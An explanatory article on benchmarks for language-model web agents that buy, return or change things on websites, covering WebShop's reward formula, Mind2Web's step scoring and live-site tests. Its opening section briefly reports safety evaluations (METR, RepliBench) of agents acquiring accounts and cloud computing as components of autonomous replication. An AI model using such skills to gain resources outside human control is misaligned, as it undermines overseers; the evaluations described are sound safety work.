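# Benchmarks of language-model agents carrying out transactions on websites

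## What a web transaction asks of an agent

A web agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a web page, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and reads the page that results. It works in an ordinary browser, through the same buttons and forms people use, so it needs no special connection to the site. Since about 2022, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how often these agents succeed at things like buying an item, filing a form or changing a setting on a website. In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) list mostly routine uses: filling in repetitive administrative forms, finding a good price and copying entries between calendars. They add that web agents could help people with impaired sight use sites they find hard to navigate.

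Safety evaluators measure the same skill for another reason. An AI system operating outside anyone's control would need accounts, money and computing power, and it could get much of this through websites. Kinniment, Koba Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, tested four agents on twelve tasks related to this kind of autonomy and noted that the agents often failed to create accounts with web services. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a later set of tests, splits autonomous replication into component skills. One of these is signing up for a cloud-computing account, and by then the models were good at navigating computing providers' websites. A model that fails the component tests probably cannot replicate autonomously, but passing them all does not show that it can, because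 it might still fail when it has to combine the skills. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, with results from the third quarter of 2025, the institute found several of these skills improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments.

Research on web agents began before agents were built on large language models. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues built a platform on which agents did web tasks with raw keyboard and mouse actions. They cached each site's traffic to make an offline copy, and trained the agents by imitation and by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). A year later, *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) introduced MiniWoB++, which has longer tasks, looser wording and layouts that vary between attempts. Its tasks run on toy pages, which *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) describes as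 160 by 210 pixels, with tasks ranging from one button click to a whole form and a positive reward only for full success. High scores on these pages are weak evidence that an agent can handle a shop with thousands of products and a customer's order history. The ambition behind the early work has lasted, though. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, an OpenAI developer said the codename for the computer-use part of the company's ChatGPT agent was "World of Bits 2".

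### Transactions and lookups

A transactional task changes something the site stores, such as an order, a booking, a saved address or a published review, while a lookup leaves the site unchanged and ends in an answer. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on working copies of websites, similarly separates information seeking ("When was the last time I bought shampoo") and plain navigation from operations on content and configuration, which include purchases, posts and privacy settings. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a corrected release of the same benchmark, labels every task as retrieve, navigate or mutate, and requires the agent to declare which it has done. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, sorts its tasks into information-seeking, state-changing and unachievable.

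Most benchmarks mix tasks that change a site with tasks that only read it. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine earlier benchmarks and labelled five as mixed and four as read-only. None consisted mainly of tasks that change a site. The comparison is part of the paper's case for its own benchmark, so the labels deserve some caution, but the mixing is real. A single success rate over a mixed set does not show how many successes changed anything.

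The line between looking something up and carrying out a transaction is not always sharp. *SGR-Bench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 lookups whose answers appear only after the agent has set the right filters, views or scopes on a specialised data site. Li, Shen and colleagues audited 156 failed runs and found that the most common faults were a search scope that had drifted from the request (37.2%) and a criterion that did not match it (27.6%). Often the agent had found the right website but left it in the wrong state. Setting a filter correctly takes much the same care as filling in a form, but a wrong order is harder to undo than a wrong answer because it may already be on its way.

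### One return, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a customer of an online shop tells an agent to return the kettle from the March order because it arrived cracked. The customer has already signed in. The March order holds three items, and an April order contains another kettle. The shop's return form is on a separate page and has an empty field for the item number.

| Page on the screen | Action | Where it can go wrong |
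|---|---|---|
| Order history | Scroll down and click the March order | The April order also lists a kettle |
| March order | Click "Item details" for the kettle | Three items have three identical links |
| Item details | Note the item number and open the return form | The number disappears when the page changes |
| Return form | Type the item number | A digit is missing, or the number belongs to another item |
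| Return form | Select "Arrived damaged" as the reason | "Changed my mind" is the default |
| Return form | Click "Submit" | The form rejects the entry, or nothing happens |
| Confirmation | Compare the details with the request, then stop | The page confirms a return, but of the wrong item |

*WARC-Bench* (2025) defines the agent's task at each step as finding the next action that will eventually lead to success, given the goal, an observation of the page, a set of allowed actions and the history of earlier observations and decisions. The agent repeats this step until the task is complete or it judges the task infeasible, then ends the run. Zhou and colleagues describe the same process formally. When the site is in state *s*, the agent picks action *a*ₜ from the instruction *i*, the current observation *o*ₜ and all earlier actions and observations. A transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*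 then gives the next state.

The agent observes much less than the full state. In the example, the state includes the shop's whole database of orders, but the agent receives one page at a time. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues therefore treat the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. In *WebArena*, the function *T* is deterministic because the sites are private copies. On live sites, however, the same action can have different consequences depending on the login, the session's history and changes made by other services, as Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*.

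An agent can observe a page through its code, its accessibility tree or a screenshot. The code, parsed into a tree of elements (the document object model, or DOM), is detailed and long. The accessibility tree, a text outline made for screen readers, keeps only the elements relevant to the page's content, each with its role, its text and a few properties. A screenshot adds what both leave out, such as colours, the contents of images and whether one element covers another. On the March order page, the accessibility tree might list three identical links called "Item details", while the screenshot shows which one is next to the picture of the kettle. Some agents receive both. *Plan-MCTS* (2026), for example, combines an accessibility tree with a screenshot on which each control has a visible tag.

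An agent can usually do what a person does at a browser, which is click, type, select from a menu, scroll, go back, and stop. It commonly specifies the target of an action by an identifier or by screen coordinates. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe BrowserGym, an interface shared by several benchmarks, in which click("169") presses the element with that identifier and mouse_click(x=121, y=197) presses whatever is at that point on the screen. With identifiers, the agent picks an entry from a list, while coordinates require it to locate the control in an image of the page. *WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks that uses the same interface, notes that an experimenter can also let the agent run arbitrary Python code in the browser, which is more flexible but less like what a person does.

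The harness is the software around the model that supplies its observations, carries out its actions, and adds memory, planning or retries. In a basic harness described by Kinniment and colleagues, a program sends the model the goal and the types of action available. The model writes some reasoning and then an action. The program executes the action and adds the reasoning, the action and the result to the model's next input. When that input grew too long, their simplest harness dropped the earliest actions. In the kettle example, this could remove the item number before the agent reached the form, and better clicking would not recover it. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models in one harness, which at least removes that source of difference between them.

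Benchmarks also set a step budget, the most actions an agent may take before the attempt counts as failed. *NNetNav* (2024) allowed 40 steps on WebArena and 20 on MiniWoB++ when collecting practice runs. The return takes eight or nine actions if all goes well. A budget of 20 leaves room for a mistake, but a dozen clicks on a button that doesn't work would use up the rest.

### The skills inside the task

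Grounding means finding the right control on the page or screen for an intended action. An agent may rightly plan to open the details of the kettle but click the link for the toaster. Dong and colleagues count a failure as a grounding failure when the agent's intention is plausible but it selects the wrong coordinates or the wrong control.

The item number creates a multi-page dependency, which means a later page needs information or a choice from an earlier one. *StressWeb* (2026) builds such dependencies deliberately. It first breaks a task into steps over several pages, specifying the changes along the way and the final condition for success, and then constructs a website to fit. Handling these dependencies requires state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of what the agent has done, what has changed and which conditions still apply. For the return, that record includes the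 item number, the month of the order, the reason, and whether the form was submitted successfully. An agent that forgets it has submitted the form may submit it again and open a second return.

Recovery means noticing that an action went wrong or had no effect and correcting it, for example by re-entering a number that a form rejected because a digit was missing. Harnesses can help with part of this. When an action fails outright in BrowserGym, for instance because a drop-down menu covers the button, the next observation includes the error message and the agent can try something else. A click that goes through but changes nothing produces no error message, so the agent has to infer the failure from the unchanged page.

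Verification means checking that the intended change took effect. A page that lists the kettle, the March order and a return number is much better evidence of this than a page headed "Thank you". *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) includes such checks, along with recovery from rejected forms, in a benchmark of agents for blind and visually impaired users. In 43 of its 225 tasks, the agent must stop before an important final action, such as pressing the payment button, and hand control back to the user. An agent should also stop if the shop's return period has expired, and report that the return is impossible.

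These skills are easier to define than to tell apart in a failed run. An agent that opens the April order will enter the wrong number in the form and receive a confirmation for the wrong kettle, so the error becomes visible several pages after its cause. Dong and colleagues attribute each failure to the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful. Under their rule, repeatedly clicking a dead button is a planning failure if the agent has no other strategy to try, and a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but does not notice that the click did nothing.

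### Ways to score an attempt

The simplest method compares each of the agent's actions with the action a person took at the same point in a recorded demonstration. It does not need a working website, but an agent loses marks if it reaches the March order through the search box when the person scrolled. Zhou and colleagues criticise the method for ignoring alternative solutions and whether the actions would have worked.

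Their preferred method for transactions is a final-state check, a program that inspects the site after the attempt to see whether the agent made the requested change. The program fetches the relevant content through a database query, a call to the site's own interface or a selector on the page, and compares it with what the task requires. For the kettle, it would look for a return with the right order, item and reason. The agent's route no longer matters, but the check covers only what its author thought to include. A program that checked only for the kettle's return would pass an agent that had also sent back the toaster. ServiceNow scores from both recorded network traffic and the agent's own statement of what it did. It says it uses both because, under the original scoring, an agent asked to retrieve data could pass by reaching the right page without reading the data. The ServiceNow changelog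 explains that an agent that ran out of steps on the right page could also pass.

For lookup tasks, a benchmark needs to check the agent's answer against a reference answer. *WebArena* has three versions of this check, which require the answer to match the reference exactly, to contain it, or to have the same meaning as judged by a language model. The second version is weak because an agent asked for one order number can pass by listing all of them.

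When a program can't inspect the result, a person or a model has to read the trajectory, the full record of the attempt. Kinniment and colleagues had a person classify each run as complete, partially complete or not complete, following written instructions for the task. People are slow and expensive, so many newer benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the task was done. Model judges suit live websites because researchers can't access the sites' databases. In *ClawBench*, the judge receives the instruction, a person's reference run and the agent's run. If the agent reached the final submission, the judge also receives its contents, which the benchmark blocks before they reach the site. Checkers and judges both make errors, which can be large enough to change how agents compare.

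A benchmark designer must decide how to score an unfinished task. Under binary completion, an agent gets credit only if it meets every requirement, and the success rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the total. An agent that fills in a return form perfectly but never submits it gets zero. A partial score would give it credit for the weighted share of checkpoints it passed, perhaps five of seven. That is informative for a developer, but it doesn't help a customer whose return was never submitted. WebShop, a simulated shop introduced in 2022, gives partial credit.

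## WebShop, a simulated shop with a graded score

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which an agent reads a shopper's request, looks for a suitable product and buys it. Yao, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University introduced it in *WebShop* (2022). They wanted longer tasks than the toy pages of earlier research offered, and a program rather than a person to grade the result. They filled the shop with 1,181,436 products from amazon.com in five categories: fashion, beauty, electronics, furniture and food.

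Crowd workers wrote the requests. Each worker saw a product from the catalogue, with its attributes and buying options, and wrote an instruction that would lead an assistant to it without copying the title. An attribute is a property that the agent has to work out from the product's description, and an option is something the buyer selects on the product page, such as a size or colour. The workers wrote 12,087 instructions, averaging about 16 words each. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The benchmark stores it internally as two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit.

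The shop has a search page, results pages, a page for each product and pages with further product details. The agent types a query on the search page and picks a text button on every other page. In the original experiments, agents worked from a simplified text version of the shop, while people used ordinary web pages. Because the agent chooses from a list of buttons, WebShop hardly tests grounding.

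WebShop's search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query and returns at most 50. When Yao and colleagues entered the whole instruction as the query, the intended product was among the first ten results about a third of the time and missing from all 50 more than half the time. An agent may therefore need to reword its search, compare several products and go back to an earlier one. Clicking "Buy" ends the attempt and triggers scoring.

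### The reward formula

The reward *r* for a purchase lies between 0 and 1. In simpler notation than the original paper's, it is:

*r* = *t* × (*a* + *o* + *p*) / (*A* + *O* + 1)

The request has *A* attributes and *O* options, and the purchase matches *a* of the attributes and *o* of the options. The term *p* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and the 1 in the denominator stands for that price requirement. The factor *t* measures whether the agent bought the right type of product.

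Suppose a shopper asks for a lightweight, waterproof jacket in navy, size large, for under 60 dollars. The agent finds a suitable jacket for 50 dollars and selects navy, but buys it in size medium. Both attributes (lightweight and waterproof) match, one of the two options (color) matches, the price is within the limit and the product type is right, so *r* = 1 × (2 + 1 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 4/5 = 0.8. The attempt doesn't count as a success, because success requires *r* = 1. Yao and colleagues report the success rate alongside a task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100. An agent that earned 0.8 on every task would have a task score of 80 and a success rate of zero.

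The type factor prevents an agent from earning much credit for the wrong kind of product. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, can both be cruelty-free, free of genetically modified ingredients and sold in packs of two. The factor is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on the product categories and on how many nouns the titles of the purchased and intended products share. Any product that meets the whole request can earn full reward, even if it isn't the one the crowd worker saw, which is sensible when a shopper just wants a red shirt.

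The formula can give substantial partial credit to a purchase that most shoppers would return. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a purchase that scored 0.4. The type and price were right, but the product had only half of the requested attributes and none of the options. (A request with two attributes and two options would give exactly this score, 2/5.) The formula also gives every requirement the same weight, so the wrong shoe size lowers the score no more than a missing minor attribute, and going over budget by one dollar lowers it as much as going over by a hundred. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a later shopping benchmark, calls this reward "loose" and adds a stricter one, in which a single unmet requirement sharply reduces the total.

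In another respect the reward is too harsh, because it relies on exact wording. Yao and colleagues rescored by hand 200 purchases made by people, accepting synonyms such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". The average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9 for expert workers and from 74.9 to 76.3 for ordinary workers. No purchase scored lower by hand than by program. The WebShop project site describes a second version with new attribute and option scoring, intended to bring the reward closer to human judgement.

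### Results from 2022

Yao and colleagues tested their agents and a group of crowd workers on the same 500 instructions.

| Shopper | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Crowd workers, average | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Crowd workers, experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

These figures are out of date. The learned agents used BART to write search queries and BERT to choose buttons, both tiny language models by current standards, and they learned from about a thousand recorded human shopping sessions. The fixed rule pasted the instruction into the search box and bought the first result without selecting any options. It still earned almost half of the available reward, so a task score in the forties is little evidence of skill on this test.

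Reinforcement learning raised the average score but slightly lowered the success rate. After this training, the agent visited fewer than five pages per attempt, down from 9.4. It did better on attributes, product type and price, but its option score fell from 45.2 to 38.9. The average score can rise while the success rate falls because the reward is graded, so an agent can earn most of the points without choosing a size.

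A careful shopper could probably do better than the experts' 59.6% success rate. The experts were the best seven of 13 trained workers, yet individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%. The weaker workers often bought the first plausible item without looking further, and the scoring matched synonyms harshly.

The biggest gap between experts and agents was in choosing options, where the experts scored 73.9. The experts also explored more, visiting 11.3 pages on average. One task was to buy white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The expert first searched using the words of the request, then switched to "66 x 66 blackout shades", because sellers tend to abbreviate dimensions, and earned full reward. The agent trained with reinforcement learning searched for shades 65 inches wide, opened one product and bought it without choosing a size, earning a reward of 0.2. In another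 task, the expert looked at several pillow covers before returning to the first. Returning to an earlier product takes memory, which the agents lacked, but giving the imitation agent its previous observation and last five actions lowered its score to 57.3.

Yao and colleagues tested whether searching or choosing was the bigger problem by writing a program with access to the hidden reward. For each query, it tried every product in the results with every combination of options and bought the one with the highest reward. It succeeded on 85.4% of tasks when the query was the instruction itself, and on 87.8% with the experts' final queries. The search results therefore usually contained something suitable, and the agents failed mostly because they didn't pick it or set its options correctly. Many of the program's successful purchases must have been substitutes, because the intended product was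 often missing from the results. The program is only a diagnostic tool, as it needs hundreds or thousands of steps per task.

Yao and colleagues also tested the agents on amazon.com and ebay.com without further training, using 100 of the test instructions and scoring the results by hand. The agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 25% of tasks on Amazon and 21% on eBay, not far below its rate in the simulated shop. People succeeded on 65% and 40%, but they took an average of 815 seconds per task, compared with less than eight seconds for the learned agents on Amazon.

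In this transfer, only the agent's searches and product views reached the real sites. Scripts converted each live page into WebShop's text format, and the agent's option choices and final "Buy" stayed inside the researchers' software. The experiment is decent evidence that skill at reading and choosing products carries over to real listings, but it did not test a real checkout.

### A training ground in 2025 and 2026

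Researchers now use WebShop mainly to train agents and compare learning methods. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, which are inexpensive in a simulated shop and leave no real orders to cancel. Software can also return the shop to an earlier state, which would be very hard in a real shop because stock and prices change and orders can't be rewound. *SERO* (2026) describes a training method that restores the page, history and selected options from the middle of a failed attempt, then has a program that knows the target product complete the purchase. Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use rewinding to work out which actions mattered. They restore the shop just before and just after a short run of actions and let the agent finish the task eight times from each point. If the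 agent succeeds more often from the later point, those actions receive extra credit.

Small models can perform well on WebShop after training. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, by starting it near the end of a successful purchase and gradually moving the start back towards the search page. The trained model reached a task score of 92.5 and a success rate of 82.6%. Without training, the same model succeeded on 7.8% of tasks, and training with GRPO, a standard method that compares several attempts at one task, raised this to 66.1%. Two older general-purpose models with no WebShop training, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 23.7% and 35.9%. Du and colleagues took these comparison figures from earlier papers. The result is good evidence that training in WebShop improves performance there, but much weaker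 evidence that the small model would outperform the general-purpose models on other shopping sites.

The task score and the success rate can rank agents differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often than the 2022 imitation agent, but its task score was only 42.5, against 59.9. Calculated from these results, the average reward for a failed attempt was about 0.10 for Gemini and 0.43 for the imitation agent. One likely reason is that many of Gemini's failures ended without a purchase and so received no reward, whereas even a careless purchase usually receives some.

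Comparisons between papers are risky because "WebShop" now refers to several different tests. The version in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has 1,000 products and requests generated by a program. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) uses 100,000 products and 1,021 requests written by people. In *TSBPO*, Yu, Mu and Zhang (2026) report a success rate of 81.07% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters in the 1,000-product shop. Jung and colleagues kept the original division into 10,587 training requests and 500 test requests, and their newer models with two and four billion parameters succeeded on between 38% and 48% of tasks, depending on the learning method. Finding a jacket among 1,000 products is presumably easier than finding one among a million, so these figures can't show which method is better. The limit on actions per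 task also varies, from 15 in several of the training studies to 25 in *Repairs for Whom?*.

Even within a single version, results can vary between runs because the original code draws prices and price limits at random each time it starts. The same purchase could be within budget in one run and over it in the next. *ExpeL* (2023), a study of agents that learn from experience, replaced the random values with averages, and *Repairs for Whom?* fixed the random seed.

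The graded score is useful when full successes are rare. *Repairs for Whom?* ran a pilot on 30 instructions, in which only 7% of attempts earned full reward, and made the average reward its main measure before the formal runs began. Detecting a difference between methods from full successes alone would have required far more attempts.

Researchers also use WebShop to test whether agents can improve without retraining. Zhao and colleagues let agents write down lessons from failed purchases, then gave them 80 new requests. The average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, fell from 31.06 to 23.79, while that of Qwen3.5-27B rose from 21.64 to 32.18 under a different method of storing lessons. In most of the combinations they tried, scores changed little or fell. When agents receive the lessons may also matter. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*,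 Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents generally did better when they could ask for notes from earlier tasks than when they received them at the start or at every step.

Agents still struggle with product options. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 62 failed purchases by cause. In half of them, the agent found broadly the right product but chose the wrong size, colour or quantity. Another 27% ran out of steps, and 15% ended with the wrong kind of product. In one failure, the agent clicked "Buy Now" on a page where the button didn't work, received an error message and repeated the click until it had used all 15 steps, although going back one page would have solved the problem.

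### The missing parts of a purchase

WebShop tests one part of shopping, choosing the right product for a request. Researchers can run trials with few resources and get an exact reward for each. *SkillPyramid* (2026) describes WebShop's procedure as relatively shallow, with success depending heavily on the details of each item. The agent doesn't sign in, fill a cart, enter an address or pay. WebShop's simplified pages also lack the clutter of a real shop, such as a pop-up that covers the button the agent needs.

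WebShop keeps no record of purchases, so an agent could not return the cracked kettle from the earlier example. The agent also never has to read a confirmation page, or work out whether a slow page has already accepted an order before clicking again. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can verify a transaction or avoid placing it twice.

Yao and colleagues point out that some requests include options so specific that an agent can use them to find the product while ignoring the rest of the instruction. Every request was also based on a product in the full catalogue, so the original test doesn't measure whether an agent can recognise that the shop doesn't sell what the customer wants.

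## Mind2Web, recorded demonstrations scored click by click

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on recordings from 137 real websites, whereas WebShop uses one shop with tidy pages. The agent receives a saved page from a session in which a person carried out a task, along with the person's earlier actions, and has to predict what the person did next, so it never operates a website itself. Deng, Gu and colleagues built the dataset because they wanted agents that could work on any website, and earlier datasets used simplified sites or covered only a few.

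### How people recorded the tasks

Deng and colleagues picked three to five popular websites in each of 31 domains and hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers proposed tasks for a site and then demonstrated them. Each task gives a goal without the steps, such as renting a minivan in Brooklyn from 5 to 8 April for a 22-year-old.

For each step, the worker clicked an element on the page. The recording tool blocked the click and had the worker choose an operation, which it then performed and recorded. Workers practised beforehand, closing pop-ups and clearing CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep bots out) so that neither would appear in the recording. Deng and colleagues reviewed all 2,411 demonstrations, discarded 61 and edited the descriptions of 390 others. The remaining 2,350 tasks have an average of 7.3 actions each.

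Some tasks, such as scheduling an appointment or posting a comment, would have changed something on a real site. For these, the tool had an operation called "Click (Fake)", which it recorded as an ordinary click but didn't carry out. The recording of an appointment task therefore ends with a click and has no confirmation page. Mind2Web can test whether an agent finds the submit button, but not whether it checks that the submission worked.

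Each stored step contains the page before the action, the element the person used and the operation (clicking, typing or selecting from a menu). Typing and selecting steps also include a value, such as "New York". The saved page includes its code, layout and recorded network traffic. The average page has 1,135 elements, compared with 38 in WebShop.

Deng and colleagues used 1,009 tasks for training and divided the rest into three tests. The cross-task test has 252 new tasks on websites from the training set. The cross-website test has 177 tasks on new websites in domains the training set covers. The cross-domain test has 912 tasks from two domains, information and services, which are not in the training set.

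### A shortlist and a choice

A page with a thousand elements was too long or too expensive for the language models of 2023, so Deng and colleagues built a two-stage agent called MindAct. First, a small model with 86 million parameters scores every element by how well it fits the task and the actions so far. The 50 best go to a larger model, which answers multiple-choice questions, each with up to five elements and the option "None". The elements it picks are regrouped into new questions until only one remains or the model has rejected them all. The larger model also predicts the operation and any text to type.

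The larger model could choose only from the shortlist, which contained the right element 88.9% of the time on new tasks, 85.3% on new websites and 85.7% on new domains. It was therefore bound to fail on more than a tenth of steps. Multiple choice still worked much better than asking a model to write out the target element. The smallest version of Flan-T5 that Deng and colleagues tried completed 41.0% of steps on new tasks with multiple choice and 17.5% by writing out the element.

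### Four scores

Element accuracy is the share of steps on which the agent picks the right element. Operation F1 measures how closely the words of the predicted operation and value match the recorded ones. It combines precision (the share of predicted words that are right) with recall (the share of recorded words that the agent produced). If the person typed "New York City" and the agent types "New York", all three predicted words (TYPE, New, York) are right, but the fourth recorded word, City, is missing. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.75, so F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.86.

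Step success rate is the share of steps on which the agent gets both the element and the operation right, including any value the operation requires. Task success rate is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds. Deng and colleagues average the step-level scores within each task before averaging across tasks, so long and short tasks count equally.

| Test | Model | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success | Task success |
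|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Flan-T5-XL | 55.1% | 75.7% | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New tasks | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 60.6% | 36.2% | 2.0% |
| New websites | Flan-T5-XL | 42.0% | 65.2% | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| New websites | GPT-4 | 35.8% | 51.1% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| New domains | Flan-T5-XL | 42.1% | 66.5% | 39.6% | 2.9% |
| New domains | GPT-4 | 37.1% | 46.5% | 26.4% | 2.0% |

Flan-T5-XL was fine-tuned on the training tasks, while GPT-4 received only three examples in its prompt. To save money, Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 50 tasks per test, so each task accounts for 2.0 percentage points in the last column. For Flan-T5-XL, new domains were about as hard as new websites in familiar domains, which suggests that unfamiliar page designs cause more trouble than unfamiliar subjects.

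### Why good step scores give poor task scores

On new tasks, Flan-T5-XL got about half of the steps right but completed only one task in twenty. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 90% of steps right would therefore complete 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of seven-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would need to get 98.5% of steps right.

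Steps aren't independent. For Flan-T5-XL on new tasks, the formula gives 0.52 to the power of 7.3, or about 0.8%, well below the actual 5.2%. Part of the difference arises because tasks vary in length, and an agent is far more likely to get every step right in a two-step task than in a twelve-step one. Successes probably also cluster, since an agent that can handle one form on a website tends to handle the next. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its seven-step tasks and 81% on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but it completes 58% of the tasks, compared with the 48% the formula gives.

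On a live website, steps also affect one another. An agent that enters the wrong departure city will see the wrong flights on every later page, so one mistake can spoil the rest of the task. The agent can also notice the mistake, go back and still complete the task. Neither can happen in Mind2Web, because it scores each step against a recorded demonstration.

### Always back on the recorded path

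Before each prediction, the agent receives the recorded page and the recorded history, regardless of what it predicted earlier. In the kettle example, an agent that clicked the April order would fail that step but still see the page for the March order next. It would never have to recover from its mistake, or decide when to stop, because the task ends when the recording does.

A valid alternative, such as using the search box where the person scrolled, also counts as an error, and one such step fails the whole task. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they accept equivalent elements on the same page. Their program finds the nearest clickable element around the target and accepts any visible part inside it, so clicking the text on a button counts as clicking the button.

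The scoring still marks some equivalent choices as wrong. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that it rejected elements that did the same thing as the target but were deeper in the page's structure. The benchmark also requires an agent to type into a field immediately, so an agent that clicks the field first doesn't match the recording.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call this problem partial verifiability: an action that matches the recording is right, but one that doesn't match may be right too. They also prove a lower limit on an agent's live success rate, *J*:

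*J* ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *η*)

Here *H* is the number of steps, *M* is the share of actions that match the recordings, and *η* is the share that don't match but are valid. *C* measures how much more often the agent reaches certain states than the recordings do, and it is at least 1. With seven steps, 90% valid actions and *C* = 1, the formula guarantees a success rate of 1 − 7 × 0.1 = 30%. This is lower than the earlier 48% because the proof doesn't assume independent steps. If *C* is 2, the result is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also requires the agent to stay within states that the recordings cover, and one wrong click on a real website could take it outside them.

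Recorded scores can still be useful for comparing closely related models. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of their own models on two Android benchmarks, one recorded and one interactive. The correlation between the scores was 0.89 when training kept the models close to their starting point, and 0.63 when it did not. This is decent evidence for phone tasks, but it may not apply to Mind2Web.

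### SeeAct on recordings and live websites

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested the same agents on recordings and on live websites. Their agent, SeeAct, gives a screenshot to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4V describes the next action in words and then picks the matching element from a shortlist. In another version, a person carried out the action the model described, which removed most grounding errors. Zheng and colleagues compared both versions with MindAct agents on 90 tasks, 30 from each Mind2Web test.

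| Agent | Recorded, no errors | Recorded, one error allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct with Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| MindAct with GPT-4 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct with human grounding | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct completed three tasks on the recordings and 34 on live websites. Flan-T5-XL completed four on the recordings but eight live, so the recorded test ranked these two agents in the wrong order. Allowing one error on the recordings widened the gap, with Flan-T5-XL scoring twice as high as SeeAct.

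Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the recording showing only one of the many workable routes through a task. Flan-T5-XL was also trained on Mind2Web's demonstrations and may have picked up the workers' habits, which would help it more on recordings than on live sites. On live sites, an agent can also recover from a mistake and still complete the task. In one example, GPT-4V noticed that a phone number was in the wrong format and described how to correct it.

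The two settings differed in other ways. Zheng and colleagues updated tasks with old dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked. A person watched each live run, closed pop-ups and decided whether the agent had succeeded. For safety, the agents could not log in or make final submissions, so none of the live successes includes a completed order. The sample is small enough that GPT-4's lead over Flan-T5-XL on live websites, 12 tasks to eight, could easily be chance, but SeeAct's lead over Flan-T5-XL, 34 to eight, is too large for that.

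All four agents succeeded less often on live websites as tasks got longer. The gap between the two versions of SeeAct also widened, and Zheng and colleagues attributed this to grounding errors carrying over into later steps.

### A conversational variant

*WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) contains 2,337 demonstrations, averaging 43 turns each, recorded on 155 websites. In each one, a person gives instructions by chat and another operates the browser. Because the goal changes during the conversation, the benchmark scores each of the agent's turns by its similarity to the recorded turn instead of measuring task success. An agent gets partial credit for choosing an overlapping area of the screen or writing similar text. It still works from the recorded conversation, so this test doesn't measure whether it can recover from mistakes either.

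### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly use Multimodal-Mind2Web, a version in which Zheng and colleagues paired each saved page with its screenshot and checked that the page displayed correctly. This cleaning left three smaller test sets of 177, 142 and 694 tasks. They suit quick comparisons between parts of an agent, because every method is tested on the same pages and no website has to be running. *Bel* (2026), for example, uses the 6,418 steps in these tests to compare ways of selecting one action from several candidates.

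The recordings also serve as training data. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 213,000 web steps, about 7,300 of them from Mind2Web, to test whether an agent could choose its action directly from the model's internal state, without writing it out as text. On Mind2Web's three tests, the two models and their faster variants had step success rates of about 41% to 51%. After further training on WebArena's working websites, they completed only 12.5% to 14.6% of its test tasks. The benchmarks have different tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a step score near 50% is compatible with failing most tasks. Gan and colleagues also cropped each screenshot so that the target was visible, so the models didn't have to scroll to find it.

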